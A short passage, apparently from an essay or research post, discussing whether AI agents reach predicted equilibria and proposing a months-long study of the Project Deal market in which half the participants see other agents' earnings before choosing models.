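The evidence on whether AI agents reach predicted equilibria therefore still comes from simulated games and benchmarks. A market like Project Deal could provide some evidence from deployed agents if it ran for several months and let participants change their model each week. The organisers could show half the participants what other people's agents had earned, then compare how often each half switched models.
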